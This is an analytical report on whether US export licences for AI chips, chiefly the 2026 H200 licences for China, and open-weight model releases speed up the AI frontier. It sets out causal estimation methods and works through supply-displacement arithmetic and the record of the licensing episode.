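# Do chip export licences and open model releases speed up frontier AI? Causal methods and evidence

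## What effect is being measured, and compared with what?

AI developers train their models on specialised processors called AI chips, the best known of which come from the American company Nvidia. "Compute" is the processing power these chips supply, measured either as a stock of chips or as a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

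Governments have more control over chips than over model weights. A company needs an export licence from the US government to sell controlled American chips to certain foreign buyers. The Commerce Department widened this requirement in November 2026. Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that may supply computing power to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

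The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A common claim is that each additional export licence and open release speeds up the frontier by giving more people the means to advance AI. This combines several claims, and the public dispute is mostly about which country is ahead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, describes two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls want the United States to use its lead in compute while it lasts. Jensen Huang and others reply that tighter controls would only speed up China's move towards self-reliance. Neither position settles how much better or worse the world's best model would be. Part of Anthropic's case does concern the frontier, because Anthropic holds that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too. A narrower gap would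 then speed up the frontier by leading the United States not to slow down, whatever the Chinese labs did with their chips.

### Frontier, follower and gap

F is the capability level at the frontier, L is the level of a follower (a developer or country behind the frontier), and G = F − L is the gap between them. A licence or a release can change each of these, and researchers must specify which one they are estimating. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate, including whose capability is measured, over what period and against what alternative.

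F is a maximum over all developers, so extra chips for somebody below the top do not move it directly. They can move it if the follower overtakes, if the follower's findings reach the leader, or if the leader's own position changes because it spends more in response or loses chips that the follower bought. With invented numbers, suppose that the frontier stands at 160 points today and the follower at 150. A year later:

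| Case | Frontier | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 174 | 162 | 12 |
| Licence, chips come from extra production | 174 | 166 | 8 |
| Licence, some chips come out of the leader's supply | 173 | 166 | 7 |

The licence raises the follower by four points in both cases. The frontier is unchanged in the second row and slows down in the third. The third row also has the smallest gap, so an analyst who measured only the gap would report the largest "acceleration" in the case where the frontier had lost ground.

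Something close to the second row happened in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the American lead may have collapsed. On the index that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from many benchmarks, the best Chinese score rose from 153.6 to 157.3 that day. The frontier score stayed at 162.5, so the gap shrank from about nine points to about five. The headline is not evidence about whether the published weights later helped any developer at the frontier.

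### What a point and a month stand for

The method behind that index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give every model m one capability number C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the fit can rank two models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

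They concede that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An open release that improved everyone's coding and nothing else would therefore have only a diluted effect on the index. The index's zero and unit are also arbitrary, so an eight-point difference has no meaning until somebody compares it with a familiar jump or a rate of progress.

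The other common measure, the time horizon, has a more natural unit, which is human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o3, a frontier model of early 2025, it was about 110 minutes. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, so a horizon figure should be reported with its success rate. Frontier horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, or about every 143 days when only models from 2024 were used. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² of 0.85), so steady growth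 in the score corresponds to repeated doubling of the horizon.

Such units can be converted into months of progress. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a month of progress is about 1.2 points. A licence speeds up the frontier by a month if the best model reaches a given score a month sooner than it would have without the licence.

The conversion is much less settled for gaps. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate, from a paper quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, is three to six months. In its AI Index the same month, Stanford University declared the American lead over China "effectively closed" because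 the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

Part of this comes from the choice of tests, but the counting rule alone can change the lag by months. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, V4 Pro scores 149.2, a score the frontier first passed eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out. When Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, it counted a difference of up to one point as a tie. Under that rule, V4 Pro's lag shrinks to six and a half months. Dividing its distance from the best model of the week it came out (12.5 points) by the frontier's current pace of improvement gives nearly eleven months. For open against closed models in the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI reports a gap of eight points and a lag of four months, or six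 if the open model must strictly beat the older closed one.

A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. A gap of eight points equals sixteen months when the frontier rises six points a year, but about seven months when it rises fourteen. A follower that stays eight points behind can therefore appear to be catching up when the gap is measured in months, only because the leaders have sped up.

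All of these figures also describe only published models, so a developer that holds a model back will appear on any such index to have slowed down. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their best systems, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

### A one-time gain and a faster pace

Suppose that capability follows a straight line, C(t) = a + bt, where t is in years. A licence or model release can raise a, the level, or b, the slope. If a licence adds 3.5 points once and the slope stays at 14 points a year, its beneficiary is three months ahead of where it would have been, and stays three months ahead. If the licence instead raises the slope from 14 to 15, the gain after one year is only one point, which is hard to detect in noisy data. This gain overtakes the one-time gain after three and a half years and keeps growing, so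 a study that stops after twelve months will wrongly rank the one-time gain as the larger long-run effect.

Forecasts about the November 2026 rule include both a loss of level and a lower growth rate. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Zhipu, once due in November, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Taken alone, that delay would be a loss of level. Moonshot's major releases could go from roughly six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. That would be a lower growth rate if each release still brought the same step in capability, though a longer wait might bring a bigger one. Both forecasts come from unnamed sources and are about followers.

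### The world that did not happen

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the frontier on some future date if the government grants a licence, and Y(0) the frontier on the same date if it refuses. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). We can observe only one of these outcomes, and every method in this field estimates the other, which is called the counterfactual.

The estimated effect of a licence depends on what Y(0) assumes the buyer would do without one. Buyers refused a licence can usually still get access to chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that remote access to data centres provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. A licence has a large effect if the buyer would otherwise go without chips,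 but it may have almost none if the buyer would otherwise rent similar chips in Malaysia. Y(1) must also account for whether the licence is used, since an unused licence changes nothing. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, for example, but Beijing has in effect blocked the imports.

Open releases raise the same difficulty. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores slightly higher on the ECI. If DeepSeek had not released V4 Pro's weights, open weights of similar strength would already have been available. The counterfactual for that release is therefore a world with one fewer open model but still many others.

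Published scenarios often estimate something other than the effect of export licences on frontier AI. Rhodium Group estimates that robust controls would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 to 12. But the scenario combines the withdrawal of H200 licences with a crackdown on smuggling and remote access, so it does not isolate the effect of the licences. Its outcome is also compute, so readers must infer the effect on capability. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Barath Harithas objects to using national totals at all. He projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, but argued that what matters is whether China can gather enough of them in one place for a single lab to match the Americans. If he is right, licensing a million chips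 spread over fifty buyers is a different treatment from licensing a million chips for one cluster.

### Why before and after is not enough

Using what happened before a policy to estimate Y(0) fails when something else affects both the policy and the outcome, a problem called confounding. Expectations about AI are the most likely confounder here. When investors and officials start to believe that AI will matter more, cloud companies order more chips and prices rise. Governments begin writing rules and receive more licence applications, and laboratories hire researchers and start bigger training runs. Licences, open releases and frontier progress will then all rise together even if neither policy has any effect on progress.

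A careless comparison can be misleading. The ECI frontier rose 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024. The new kind of model is the likelier explanation for the faster rise, but the US also tightened its chip restrictions in 2024, so a comparison based only on dates could suggest that export controls more than double the speed of frontier AI.

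### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes access for some actors and not for others, for reasons unrelated to how fast anyone expected them to progress. An earthquake that closed one chip plant and cut off its customers would be close to ideal. Export rules fit less well because officials choose their targets. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher, told Hindustan Times that the November 2026 rule singles out countries with known transshipment or large-scale remote access, and he mentioned servers in Thailand on which Moonshot had trained Kimi K3. So the rule applies to places where progress was already happening.

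An event study tracks an outcome in the days, weeks or months around a dated event and compares it with its earlier path. The method works well for share prices, which react within hours. Capability changes only after somebody has installed the chips and finished a training run, and by then much else has happened. The frontier also moves in jumps. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. By June 2026, its 90% prediction band for the next record was eight points wide, equal to nearly seven months of progress. An event study could not detect a policy that moved the next record by two points amid that much variation.

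Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to stand in for the missing world. It takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the others over the same period. Here are invented rates of progress, in points a year, around a rule that cuts some developers off from chips:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who lost access | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Developers who kept access | 10 | 14 | +4 |

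The affected developers sped up by 1 point a year and the others by 4, so the estimate is 1 − 4 = −3 points a year. It rests on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. It also assumes that the rule didn't affect the comparison group, which is doubtful in a market for scarce chips (this problem is called interference). Suppose the withheld chips went to the other developers and account for 2 of their 4 points. Without the rule, both groups would then have gained 2 points. The rule lowered the first group's gain by 1 point a year and raised the second group's by 2, and the estimate is still −3. That is the correct effect on the gap between the groups, but if the frontier developers are in the second group, the rule sped up the frontier by 2 points a year and the estimate doesn't show it. Any effect that is equal in both groups also cancels out.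 Without further assumptions the method measures only relative effects, which is probably the most important thing to know about it in this field.

A structural model can estimate effects on the frontier directly, but it requires stronger assumptions. The researcher writes equations for how inputs such as compute and research effort produce capability, fits them to data, and then changes one input to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The results depend heavily on elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds 4 points of capability, and that a licence for a follower leaves the leader with 5% fewer chips. The leader's capability then changes by 4 × log₂(0.95), or about −0.3 points, which is some eight days of progress at the current pace. This estimate is only as good as the assumed 4 points and 5%.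 A Bayesian causal model includes that uncertainty in the analysis. The researcher draws the assumed causes as a graph, gives each uncertain number a range of plausible values, and uses the data to narrow those ranges.

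## Does an export licence add computing power or only move it?

An export licence gives a foreign buyer access to more chips, which raises world demand but doesn't itself add manufacturing capacity. If chipmakers respond by producing more, the world gains computing power. Any part of the order that extra production doesn't cover comes from chips that other buyers would have received.

### How a new buyer affects the others

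Measure all quantities as shares of current sales, and suppose that a licence lets in a buyer who wants an extra share x. The price rises by some small percentage p. Chipmakers then raise output by s·p, where s is the elasticity of supply, and existing buyers cut their purchases by d·p, where d is the elasticity of their demand (as a positive number). The extra output and the forgone purchases together make up the new buyer's chips:

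s·p + d·p = x, so p = x/(s + d).

Total output therefore rises by x·s/(s + d), and existing buyers lose x·d/(s + d).

With x = 10%, s = 0.2 and d = 1, the price rises by 8.3%, total output rises by only 1.7%, and existing buyers get 8.3% fewer chips. Five of every six chips the new buyer receives would otherwise have gone to existing buyers. The two elasticities are illustrative. The formula is an approximation for small x, because it ignores that the new buyer also orders slightly less as the price rises.

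A 10% share is towards the high end for the H200. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the American rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to one million chips. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, a million H200s would sell for $27 billion. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to October 2026. At that pace, a million H200s would be about 6% of its annual data-centre sales, and the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered would be about 12.5%. Both shares would be smaller if the market included Google's and Amazon's chips.

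However, x should include only new demand. A Chinese developer that would otherwise have rented the chips abroad was already competing for them through the company it would have rented from, so its licence takes few chips from other buyers.

The formula also assumes that the price rises until demand equals supply, which does not quite describe Nvidia. In late 2026 the company was absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it had already agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). When prices don't change, buyers wait in a queue, and a new order delays other buyers' chips one for one until somebody adds capacity. But *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), from the semiconductor analysis company TechInsights, suggests that with Chinese buyers competing for the same supply, Nvidia might raise its average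 prices enough to cover the 25% surcharge on H200 sales to China. Existing customers would then pay part of that surcharge.

### The Institute for Progress test

Applicants for an H200 licence must certify that the export will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. The rule doesn't include a method for checking this, so IFP proposed one. Under that method, an export counts as diversion if it uses up stock that American customers would have bought, or if making the chips takes capacity that would have produced equally or more advanced chips for those customers.

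IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting chips already in stock would divert them from other buyers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Quarterly sales of the H200 and the older H100 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But H200s already in data centres were fully used, and their median rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. Some American companies might have bought the stock at the Chinese price, which was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers were asking in the United States. Others may pay as little as $17,000 to $19,000, so the Chinese price would not have attracted them.

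IFP would call the export diversion if even one American buyer would have taken a chip on the Chinese terms. That test may suit licensing decisions, but it is a poor guide to the effect on AI progress because it treats one lost sale the same as half a million. The chips in stock had already used their share of factory capacity, so sending idle ones to somebody who will run them adds to the compute in use, unless another buyer would have bought them.

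IFP judged the evidence strong that making new H200s for China diverts supply from American customers. It set three conditions for diversion: Chinese and American orders must compete for at least one manufacturing input, at least one of those inputs must be scarce, and the inputs used for China must be ones that would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

Every AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, has almost 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. In November 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could make. The H200 uses an older 4-nanometre process, so it competes for those wafers only indirectly. The two generations of production line share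 85 to 90% of their tools, and TSMC is converting older lines to the newer process, but it can't convert a line while that line is making H200s.

Competition for memory is much more direct. The H200 and the Blackwell B200 use the same type of HBM stack, and Nvidia decides which of the two gets it. All three large HBM makers had sold out their capacity for 2026, and one of them, Micron, could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand.

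TSMC's packaging lines were also oversubscribed until at least the middle of 2026, and Nvidia held more than half of the year's expected output. But an outside company, Amkor, reportedly packaged most of the H200s for China, so the packaging evidence is weaker.

For the third condition, IFP noted that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Nvidia's behaviour provided better evidence. In early March 2026, after making about 250,000 new H200s, Nvidia reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and moved the capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips for American customers. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing the counterfactual, but it is one episode known from press reports, and Nvidia said a few weeks later that it was restarting H200 production.

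### From chips to processing power

IFP's best-known figure comes from counting memory stacks. An H200 has six and a B200 has eight, so if memory is the limit, each H200 displaces 6/8 = 0.75 of a B200. Making 100,000 H200s could then delay about 75,000 B200s. The B200 is also faster, performing about 4,500 trillion operations a second in the eight-bit arithmetic common in AI work, against 1,979 trillion for the H200. For each H200 exported, American customers therefore lose 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second, 1.7 times the 1,979 trillion that China gains.

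This is an upper limit, as IFP acknowledges, because it assumes that memory makers can't supply any extra stacks. Suppose that only a fraction f of the 75,000 B200s is actually lost. Each exported H200 then changes the world's total processing power by 1 − 1.7f times the power of one H200. The total falls if f is above 1/1.7, or about 59%, and rises if f is below that.

In the supply and demand model, f is d/(s + d), so the two calculations are consistent. The table keeps x at 10% and d at 1, measures x in memory stacks, and assumes that all existing output is B200s.

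| Supply elasticity s | Total memory output | Existing buyers | Total processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10% | −4.1% |
| 0.2 | +1.7% | −8.3% | −2.5% |
| 0.7 | +4.1% | −5.9% | about 0 |
| 2 | +6.7% | −3.3% | +2.5% |

With an elasticity of 0.2, the industry produces more memory, but the world's total processing power still falls because the memory goes into slower chips. The licence adds compute only if supply is at least 0.7 times as responsive to price as demand. Even in the last row, existing buyers have less than before. If those buyers include frontier developers, a licence can increase the world's compute while reducing theirs.

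The ratio of 1.7 depends on which input runs out first. A B200 has two large processor dies, each roughly the size of the H200's single die, so if wafers were the limit and memory were plentiful, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s. The ratio would then fall to about 1.1, and the break-even share would rise to 88%. IFP also compares the H200 with Microsoft's Maia 200 chip and puts the loss at close to 2.6 times the gain, which lowers the break-even share to about 38%.

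The loss also depends on the work the chips do. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that the H200 gives about 70% as much training performance per dollar as the best Blackwell chip, but similar memory bandwidth per dollar, which is usually the bottleneck when a trained model answers users. So 1.7 probably overstates the loss for answering users. It would understate the loss if American developers made full use of the four-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips support and H200s don't.

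A licence for a million H200s could easily cover both idle stock and new production. Suppose that 700,000 came from idle stock and 300,000 from new production, with full displacement. American customers would lose 225,000 B200s, equal to about 510,000 H200s in processing power. China would gain a million H200s, so the world's net gain would be equal to about 490,000. If all million were newly made, the world would instead lose the equivalent of about 700,000, so whether the chips are idle stock or newly made matters more here than how many are licensed.

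### Whether the shortage has lasted

IFP's case for new production, made in March 2026, fails if the scarce inputs stop being scarce. They were still scarce in the autumn. In June, Wei said that demand had outstripped what TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October, after checking its customers' finances and electricity supply for itself, TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Nvidia told investors in November that it could not meet demand either.

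Memory supply looks even tighter. SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, said in October that its ordinary memory and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*, 2026). *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply.

These statements all come from sellers, who have an interest in sounding sold out, but price data support them. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that SK hynix's average selling price for ordinary memory chips rose by a percentage in the high twenties in a single quarter, and that its operating profit was 80% of revenue. Customers have also signed supply contracts, with deposits, for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The evidence on packaging is weaker. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC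 raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC called demand strong and promised enough capacity, which is milder than the "sold out" of a year earlier.

However, demand for AI chips could fall. onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026) cites the consultancy Gartner, which sees a risk of write-downs on AI projects worth $3.5 trillion and expects 80% of specialised AI cloud companies to fail or find a buyer in the coming years. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) says chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if their largest customers slowed their spending. If a slump left production lines idle, making H200s for China would not displace other chips, so a licence would add computing power.

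The shortage continues, but the 75,000 figure is out of date. It relies on the H200 and the B200 using the same memory stack, and SK hynix expected its next generation of memory, HBM4, to overtake the older HBM3E in the last quarter of 2026. Vera Rubin chips use HBM4, so Nvidia can't move a stack from an H200 to one of them, and the two now compete mostly for shared memory-making equipment. Making a new H200 therefore displaces other chips more slowly, but each chip displaced is a better one. SK hynix's managers also said that some customers are choosing stacks of eight layers instead of twelve so that they can build more chips from the memory they get. IFP's calculation doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed number of identical stacks per chip.

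### What more time and more money would change

Over several years, chipmakers can build factories, so s should be larger and the displaced share smaller. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*), but a 3-nanometre factory it announced in October will not reach mass production until the first half of 2028. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because new plants take a long time to build and the most advanced processes are difficult. These dates suggest that a licence granted in 2026 would mostly redistribute chips for its first year or two and might add to production after that.

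The elasticity in the formula measures only the extra output caused by extra demand, so fast growth alone doesn't show that supply is elastic. SK hynix expected to ship about 25% more ordinary memory in the last quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, helped by a plant that was nearing full output. That plant would have added the same supply without any licences to export H200s.

Chipmakers and opponents of strict controls argue that foreign sales pay for that extra output. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) that American demand alone is too small to fund the development of each new generation of chips, so closing off China weakens the companies that supply everybody. If Chinese revenue brought the next chip forward by a few months, frontier developers would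 be among the first to gain, which could reverse the sign of the effect.

Revenue from chip exports could help increase supply, since Nvidia said in November 2026 that it might give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand faster. But a lack of money doesn't seem to have limited supply that year. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter and had raised its purchase commitments from $119 billion to $390 billion within six months, while its sales forecast for the next quarter included no data-centre chip revenue from China. SK hynix was returning about 100 trillion won (some $75 billion) to its shareholders. Companies with that much money could already pay for more factories if factories were quick to build. The argument that export revenue speeds up expansion was stronger in May 2025, when ITIF published it and Nvidia had just reported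 a loss of $5.5 billion from the controls, and it would be strong again in a downturn.

ITIF also argues that a refusal pushes Chinese companies to build their own chips. If so, refusing a licence would eventually add to the world's computing capacity, since factories built in response to the controls would not otherwise exist. IFP disagrees. It expects Beijing to pursue self-sufficiency and reserve part of its market for domestic chips whatever chips Washington lets it buy, and it estimated that China would make only 1 to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. With output that far below Chinese demand, an imported H200 adds to China's supply and displaces few Huawei chips. IFP's argument is stronger for the near term, because factory limits constrain output whatever the incentive, but its 2026 estimate can't establish how much Chinese factories will produce in 2030.

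### Who loses the chips, and who uses them

The existing buyers who lose supply may not be frontier AI developers. According to IFP, this depends on where Nvidia gets the capacity to make H200s. If Nvidia uses capacity it has already reserved, it makes fewer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which every large American cloud company and AI developer buys. xAI would be the most exposed because it relies almost entirely on Nvidia. If Nvidia instead obtains extra capacity from TSMC, the loser could be Google, whose chips also serve Anthropic, or Apple. If it were Apple, the world would have fewer phones and more AI compute. IFP cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, up from about 60% in 2026, which would leave less non-AI production to displace.

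Not every chip that an American developer loses to exports would have been used to train a frontier model. IFP expects running finished models to take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. A developer short of chips could turn customers away or limit their use before delaying its next training run, in which case the shortage would first reduce its revenue.

A chip can also do more for a laboratory that has few of them. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and a follower has 10, and a licence takes 1.7 units from the leader and gives the follower one. Total compute falls by 0.7 units, with the leader losing 1.7% of its compute and the follower gaining 10%. If each doubling of compute adds 4 points of capability, as in the earlier invented example, the follower rises by about 0.55 points, which narrows the gap, and the leader falls by 0.1, which is less than three days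 of progress at the frontier's current pace.

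## What did the H200 licences change in practice?

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Within six months the US government had licensed almost 880,000 chips, including a comparable model from AMD. By November 2026 several large Chinese companies had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

### From announcement to halt

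On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, published a rule that it would review applications to sell such chips to China case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. Financial Express (2026) lists the conditions. Applicants had to make the certification about American supply, and exports to China and Macau could not exceed half of what went to American customers for domestic use. Chinese buyers needed screening procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. Bringing the chips into the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff.

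Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025, before the rule came out, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that by May 2026 companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell the same number each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list these licences as "Approved, not shipped".

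Beijing then held up the imports. In May, about ten Chinese companies had American clearance but none had received a chip, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Soon afterwards ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries, about 10,000 chips each, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story of 19 August.

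Most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, in a report carried by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so a chip could complete its licensed export while still in a warehouse there.

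On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason for the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The halt may not last, because on 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had been the most vocal advocate of these exports.

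### Matching the money to the chips

The reported figures count chips at different stages. The table values them all at $27,000, the Chinese price that the Institute for Progress used.

| Stage | H200s | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed to Nvidia by May 2026 | at most 655,000 | $17.7 billion |
| Reported in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 | $16.2 billion |
| Implied by revenue, quarter to 25 October | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
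| Reported deliveries to large companies, if "several" means three to six | 30,000 to 60,000 | $0.8 to $1.6 billion |

The first row is an upper limit because at least 225,000 of the 880,000 licensed chips were AMD's. The third row is also approximate, because Nvidia didn't say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200. If that total includes servers or networking equipment, the number of chips is lower.

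The revenue and delivery figures differ by up to a factor of about three. Some of the chips that Chinese companies paid for probably stayed outside the mainland, as Beijing required, and some may have gone to smaller buyers.

The Hong Kong stock is harder to explain. At $27,000 a chip, it is worth nearly seven times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter, and Kessler's testimony implies that almost none of it had arrived by mid-July. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the chips, so there was no sale to report. A large part may have arrived after 25 October, or the estimate may be too high. Nvidia's unsold stock of late 2025 was large enough to supply the Hong Kong chips, but the company would have had to ship nearly everything it had licences for in May.

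Prices inside China are consistent with the low delivery figures. On 21 October a university's procurement notice listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $66,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). A server with eight of the chips was on offer for more than 6 million yuan, about $112,000 per chip and three times the price a year earlier. These are only a few quotes from a thin market, and demand was also rising. Still, mainland buyers would probably not have faced prices at least twice the official one if the licences had relieved the shortage.

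### The forecasts and the outcome

In December 2025, IFP estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling. Unrestricted H200 exports would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Both ranges are wide partly because it was unclear how much American developers would use the four-bit arithmetic of Blackwell chips. The report's summary gives 1.2 as the low end with H200 exports, but its detailed scenarios give 1.3, or 2.1 if American developers use four-bit arithmetic.

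*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that the January rule capped exports at about 890,000 chips. It calculated that exporting that many would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. BIS later approved almost 880,000.

IAPS's percentage implies a Chinese baseline equal to at most 356,000 H200s. The 30,000 to 60,000 chips in the last row of the table would add roughly 8 to 17% to that baseline, and the 89,000 implied by revenue would add 25%. These increases would lower IFP's 21-fold advantage to between 17- and 19-fold, and its 49-fold advantage to between 39- and 45-fold. This calculation is rough because IFP counts only compute produced in 2026, while IAPS counts China's total.

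Both forecasts described what would happen if the chips arrived, so neither failed in the usual sense. The weak assumption was that Beijing would allow the purchases. IFP knew that Chinese regulators had already banned two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, but it expected Chinese companies to keep buying the H200 because China made nothing as good.

If all the licensed chips had been delivered, they would also have been split among many buyers. IAPS calculated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would need 280,000 H200s to match Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre, as it stood in March 2026. Tencent and its subsidiary together had licences for 150,000 chips, and half of those were AMD's.

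### The effect of permission and the effect of delivery

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they prescribe a drug and many patients don't take it. The average effect of the prescription then understates what the drug does for those who swallow it. If a licence works only through the chips that arrive, and each chip contributes equally,

effect of permission = share delivered × effect of full delivery.

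Suppose that 50,000 of the 880,000 licensed chips (5.7%) arrived, and that full delivery would have raised the best Chinese model by 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The licences would then have raised it by less than 0.6 points, about two weeks of progress at the frontier's current pace. An analyst who saw no change in Chinese progress could reasonably conclude that the licences had little effect, but not that H200s don't matter.

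Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the effect of full delivery, but this means dividing the effect of permission by 0.057, which multiplies any error by about 18. If an analyst can measure the effect of permission only to within one point, the estimate for full delivery is uncertain by about 18 points, more than a year of frontier progress. Diminishing returns are also a problem, because the first 50,000 chips would probably help more than the last 50,000.

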